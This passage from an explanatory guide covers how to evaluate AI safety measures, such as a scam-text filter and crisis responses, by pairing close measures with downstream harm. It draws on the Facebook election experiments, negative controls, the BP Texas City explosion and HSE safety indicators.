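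Every loss in that count came from a payment that went through the assistant, so unrelated losses do not dilute the safeguard's measured effect. The bank should still count the same customers' losses through other kinds of payment, because a fraudster might tell a customer who gets a warning to pay at a branch instead.

An accident can sometimes replace random assignment. Suppose a software fault switches off the safeguard for a week on accounts whose numbers end in an odd digit. Because nobody chose those customers, they should be no more likely than the others to meet a fraudster. Comparing the two groups would be much weaker evidence if the safeguard had failed only in a region where a wave of scams had overloaded it, since customers there were already at greater risk.

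The records condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a chatbot alerts parents when a teenager talks about self-harm, and a trial compares two equal groups of teenagers. In the group without alerts, 200 harm themselves and their parents learn of 30% of the cases. In the group with alerts, 150 harm themselves and their parents learn of 60%. A survey of parents would find 60 cases without alerts and 90 with them, an apparent increase of 50% even though self-harm fell by a quarter. Hospital records would be a better source, as long as the alerts didn't also make parents more likely to take a child to hospital.

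### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Tests of Facebook's feed are an example of large-scale downstream measurement. Many people worried that the feed was polarising users by showing them mostly content they agreed with, and a common proposal was to change the algorithm that selects the posts. Researchers at Meta and independent academics tested such changes during the 2020 US election. *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023) calls their work a remarkable collaboration.

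In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, over three months. Users with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Surveys found no significant change in their polarisation, political knowledge or other main political attitudes.

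Nyhan and colleagues ran a second experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users and cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of them. Those users saw more content from sources on the other side and less content with uncivil language, but none of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably.

A third experiment removed posts that other people had reshared. This didn't change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. But participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about current events. An evaluator who had counted only untrustworthy posts would have reported an improvement and missed the loss of knowledge.

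The newest-first feed also shows how much the choice of proximal measure can matter. It reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased untrustworthy content. The researchers detected no change in attitudes, which neither result predicted.

That null result is fairly informative because the experiments were so large. A study with 11,500 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a very small difference, about 0.04 standard deviations. The actual experiments were less precise than that, but they could have detected much smaller effects than Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could. They can't rule out an effect that takes years to appear. The researchers also changed only the participants' feeds, so the experiments don't show what would happen if the whole platform changed and politicians and newspapers adapted.

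After the election, while the experiments were still running, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that these emergency changes had reduced the misinformation the comparison group saw in the usual feed. Readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally shows people less misinformation than a newest-first feed does.

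Such a change can reverse a finding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the usual feed contains 60 untrustworthy posts per 1,000 in its normal version and 40 in its emergency version, and that the newest-first feed contains 50. The newest-first feed then has 25% more untrustworthy posts than the emergency version but about 17% fewer than the normal version.

Random assignment still made the comparison fair for those weeks. The dispute is about whether the result applies at other times, and it affects the findings on what people saw more directly than those on their attitudes. AI companies could easily have the same problem, because a company that has a serious incident during a trial will probably tighten its other safeguards immediately. Evaluators should record every such change and its date, and report the results before and after it separately.

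### Negative controls

When random assignment is impossible, an evaluator can check for confounding by measuring a negative control, an outcome that other causes of the main outcome probably affect but the safeguard cannot. If the negative control also changes, something other than the safeguard changed it and may have affected the main outcome too.

In 2006, Jackson and colleagues re-examined earlier findings that older people who got a flu vaccine were much less likely to die in the winter. They looked at deaths before the flu season, when the vaccine could not have been preventing flu. Vaccinated people were already 61% less likely to die than unvaccinated people, compared with 44% less likely during the flu season. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, and that accounted for much of the vaccine's apparent benefit.

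For the scam filter, a negative control could be the money criminals steal by copying bank cards at cash machines, because that crime needs no message. Suppose losses from scam messages fall by 12% in the year after the filter's launch, and losses from copied cards fall by 9%. If the same outside causes reduced both by 9%, the filter could account for a drop of only about 3% in scam losses.

That calculation is valid only if outside causes affect both crimes equally, and they may not. If banks had begun to delay suspicious transfers, for example, losses from scam messages would fall but losses from copied cards wouldn't. A negative control that stays flat is therefore reassuring but doesn't prove that the safeguard caused the change. Using several controls helps, especially if the evaluator picks them before seeing the data.

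### Trace single incidents

An evaluator can also start from one harmful event and work backwards to the control that failed. Suppose a fraud victim kept the fake bank message, and the company finds the same text in its logs. The company may learn that a software fault kept the filter from scanning the text, that the filter scanned it and let it through, or that the filter blocked four versions and missed the fifth. Each failure needs a different fix. If the text isn't in the logs, the fraudster may have written it himself, got it from another assistant, or edited it after he left the chat.

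The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 shows how many controls one investigation can involve. Workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. An instrument wrongly showed the level falling, and an alarm that should have warned them didn't sound. Liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded. Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007) report 15 deaths and more than 170 injuries in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*.

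Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) looked beyond the equipment and found "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP corporation", according to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007). They also found that warning signs had been present for several years. In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 people had died at the refinery.

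A case review can establish what happened, in what order, and which controls failed. With an AI system, investigators can sometimes also rerun the conversation with a repaired filter to see whether it would have blocked the text. But a review can't show how often a control fails, because it only examines cases where one failed. If a company traces 20 frauds to its assistant, the scam text got past the filter in all 20, whether the filter stops 10% of scam text or 99%.

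A case review also can't easily show that the victim would have kept the money without the AI's help, since the fraudster might have found another way to write the message. Investigators know the outcome, which tends to make the warning signs seem more obvious than they were at the time. Case reviews are most useful for discovering new kinds of failure, which the evaluator can then count in a random sample of conversations.

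### The injury rate at Texas City

BP had been measuring safety at its Texas City refinery for years. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) reports that one of its main measures, the rate of recorded injuries, was one third of the industry average. In 2004 the rate improved so much that BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus. Three people died at the refinery that year, but the official injury rate doesn't include deaths.

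After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety (CBS News, *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*). Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions at plants that handle dangerous materials. Most recorded injuries have other causes, such as falls and vehicle accidents, so a refinery's injury rate can improve while its towers and alarms deteriorate.

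A better measure was available in the number of spills and other losses of containment at the refinery, which Hopkins notes rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase of 52%. But these incidents did not affect anyone's bonus. For most of the workforce, cost-cutting determined 50% of the bonus and safety 10%, and the safety part depended on injuries.

Hopkins argues that BP's injury rate failed as a warning because it measured a different hazard. The Baker panel partly blamed BP's reliance on measures that register a problem only after something has gone wrong, but a spill count is also such a measure, and it would have warned BP. Hopkins's explanation is more useful for AI because it implies that even real harm to people can be a misleading measure if it arises differently from the harm a safeguard is meant to prevent. A company would make the same mistake if it treated a fall in complaints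 about offensive answers as evidence that its safeguards against attack planning were working.

Others besides BP made this mistake. In Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, a CSB investigator says the federal workplace safety agency concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and so paid less attention to rare catastrophes. Many managers had also believed that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones. In *Performance Indicators* (2012), a paper for a CSB hearing, Whewell calls this theory largely discredited for managing fatal accidents.

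A long period without an accident wouldn't have been reliable evidence either. Baker and colleagues warn that it can create a growing sense of complacency.

### Pair the measures for each safeguard

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommends two kinds of measure for each critical control. A leading indicator comes from routine checks that the control is working as intended, and a lagging indicator shows when the control has failed to produce its intended result. For a maintenance programme, the leading indicator might be the percentage of critical equipment inspected on schedule, and the lagging indicator the number of breakdowns due to worn parts.

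In HSE's scheme, a lagging indicator can record a near miss in which an important control failed, as well as actual injury or damage. For the scam filter, usable text reaching a user would be a lagging indicator, even though it is a proximal measure and nobody has lost money yet. An evaluator who follows the HSE approach therefore still has to decide whether to measure the final harm as well.

Hopkins finds that the guide uses "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. It sometimes classes an alarm that fails during a test as leading and sometimes as lagging. He thinks the labels matter little, and that it is clearer to separate three types of measure: safety work, failures found in tests, and failures in use. The table applies these types to two AI safeguards and adds the downstream outcome.

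| What to measure | Scam filter | Response to a user in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Filter updates that engineers install on time | Difficult replies that clinicians review on schedule |
| Failures in tests | Test requests that produce usable scam text | Test conversations with an unsafe reply |
| Failures in use | Real conversations in which usable scam text reaches the user | Real conversations in which a user at risk gets an unsafe reply |
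| Downstream outcome | Money lost to messages traced to the assistant | Self-harm among users who agree to follow-up |

Hopkins prefers to count failures in use, and to move to earlier events only when those failures are too rare to give a meaningful rate. The same reasoning can favour measuring a downstream outcome, as in his example of Chinese coal mines, where thousands of miners were dying each year. If the mines carried out more safety audits but the death rate stayed the same, he would conclude that safety management hadn't improved.

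An evaluator can also observe more events by including more sites. A single refinery may go years without a death, but the whole industry has enough deaths each year to show a trend. A regulator could likewise examine losses linked to all AI assistants together, even if each company's share is too small to study separately. This would help evaluate a rule that applies to every company, but it wouldn't show which company's filter works best.

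HSE recommends tracking only a few indicators and setting a tolerance for each leading one, which is the level at which senior managers have to be told. The managers should set the tolerance themselves instead of leaving it to the person whose work the indicator measures. For the scam filter, they might decide to investigate whenever more than 5% of test scams get through. HSE also wants an investigation every time a lagging indicator shows a failure. That is practical for a chemical plant with a few breakdowns a year, but a company with thousands of harmful answers a month would have to investigate a random sample and all the most serious cases.

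Measures of safety work need particular care if anyone's pay depends on them. Hopkins points out that a manager can increase the number of people trained without dishonesty, by shortening the course. Failure counts are harder to improve this way, though people can still under-report failures. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, cautions that leading indicators give managers a chance to act early but don't predict the future.

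### When the two measures disagree

HSE also says that if the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is satisfactory, the company is probably measuring something too far from the control that matters. If the leading indicators are good but the lagging one is poor, HSE says the control is probably ineffective.

These interpretations work well in a chemical plant, where the company controls most of what happens between the check and the failure. They should be made more cautiously when the second measure is a downstream outcome of an AI system, because banks, fraudsters and rival companies can also change that outcome.

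| Proximal measure | Downstream outcome | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | The safeguard reduced the harm, or something else did so at the same time | Whether the fall is of a plausible size, and whether a negative control fell too |
| Improves | Doesn't improve | The effect is too diluted to see, the harm moved elsewhere, or the safeguard stops only the less dangerous cases | The expected size of the effect, other routes, and the severity of what still gets through |
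| Doesn't improve | Improves | An outside cause reduced the harm, people reported less of it, or the safeguard works in a way the proximal measure misses | Negative controls, reporting rates, and what users do differently |
| Doesn't improve | Doesn't improve | The safeguard isn't working, or more attackers are hiding its benefit | The same requests with the safeguard on and off, and individual incidents |

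Before using the table, the evaluator should calculate how much the downstream outcome ought to change if the safeguard works as well as the proximal measure suggests. The scam filter should reduce total reported fraud by about 1%. If the estimated change is a 1% increase, with a confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 6% increase, the result doesn't contradict the proximal measure. In the bank's trial, a 50% fall in fraudulent payments that get past the safeguard ought to reduce losses through the assistant by about half, so the same interval, from a 4% fall to a 6% increase, would be strong evidence that something was wrong.

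If a well-run randomised trial shows that a safeguard makes the downstream outcome worse, that result should outweigh the measure taken close to the safeguard. Suppose clinicians rate the replies from a new crisis response above those from the old one, but more of the users who receive it harm themselves. The company should stop using it before anyone has worked out why, as the CAST researchers did when patients on the heart drugs began dying more often. The clinicians' grading guide will also need to change, because it gave higher scores to the replies that did more harm.
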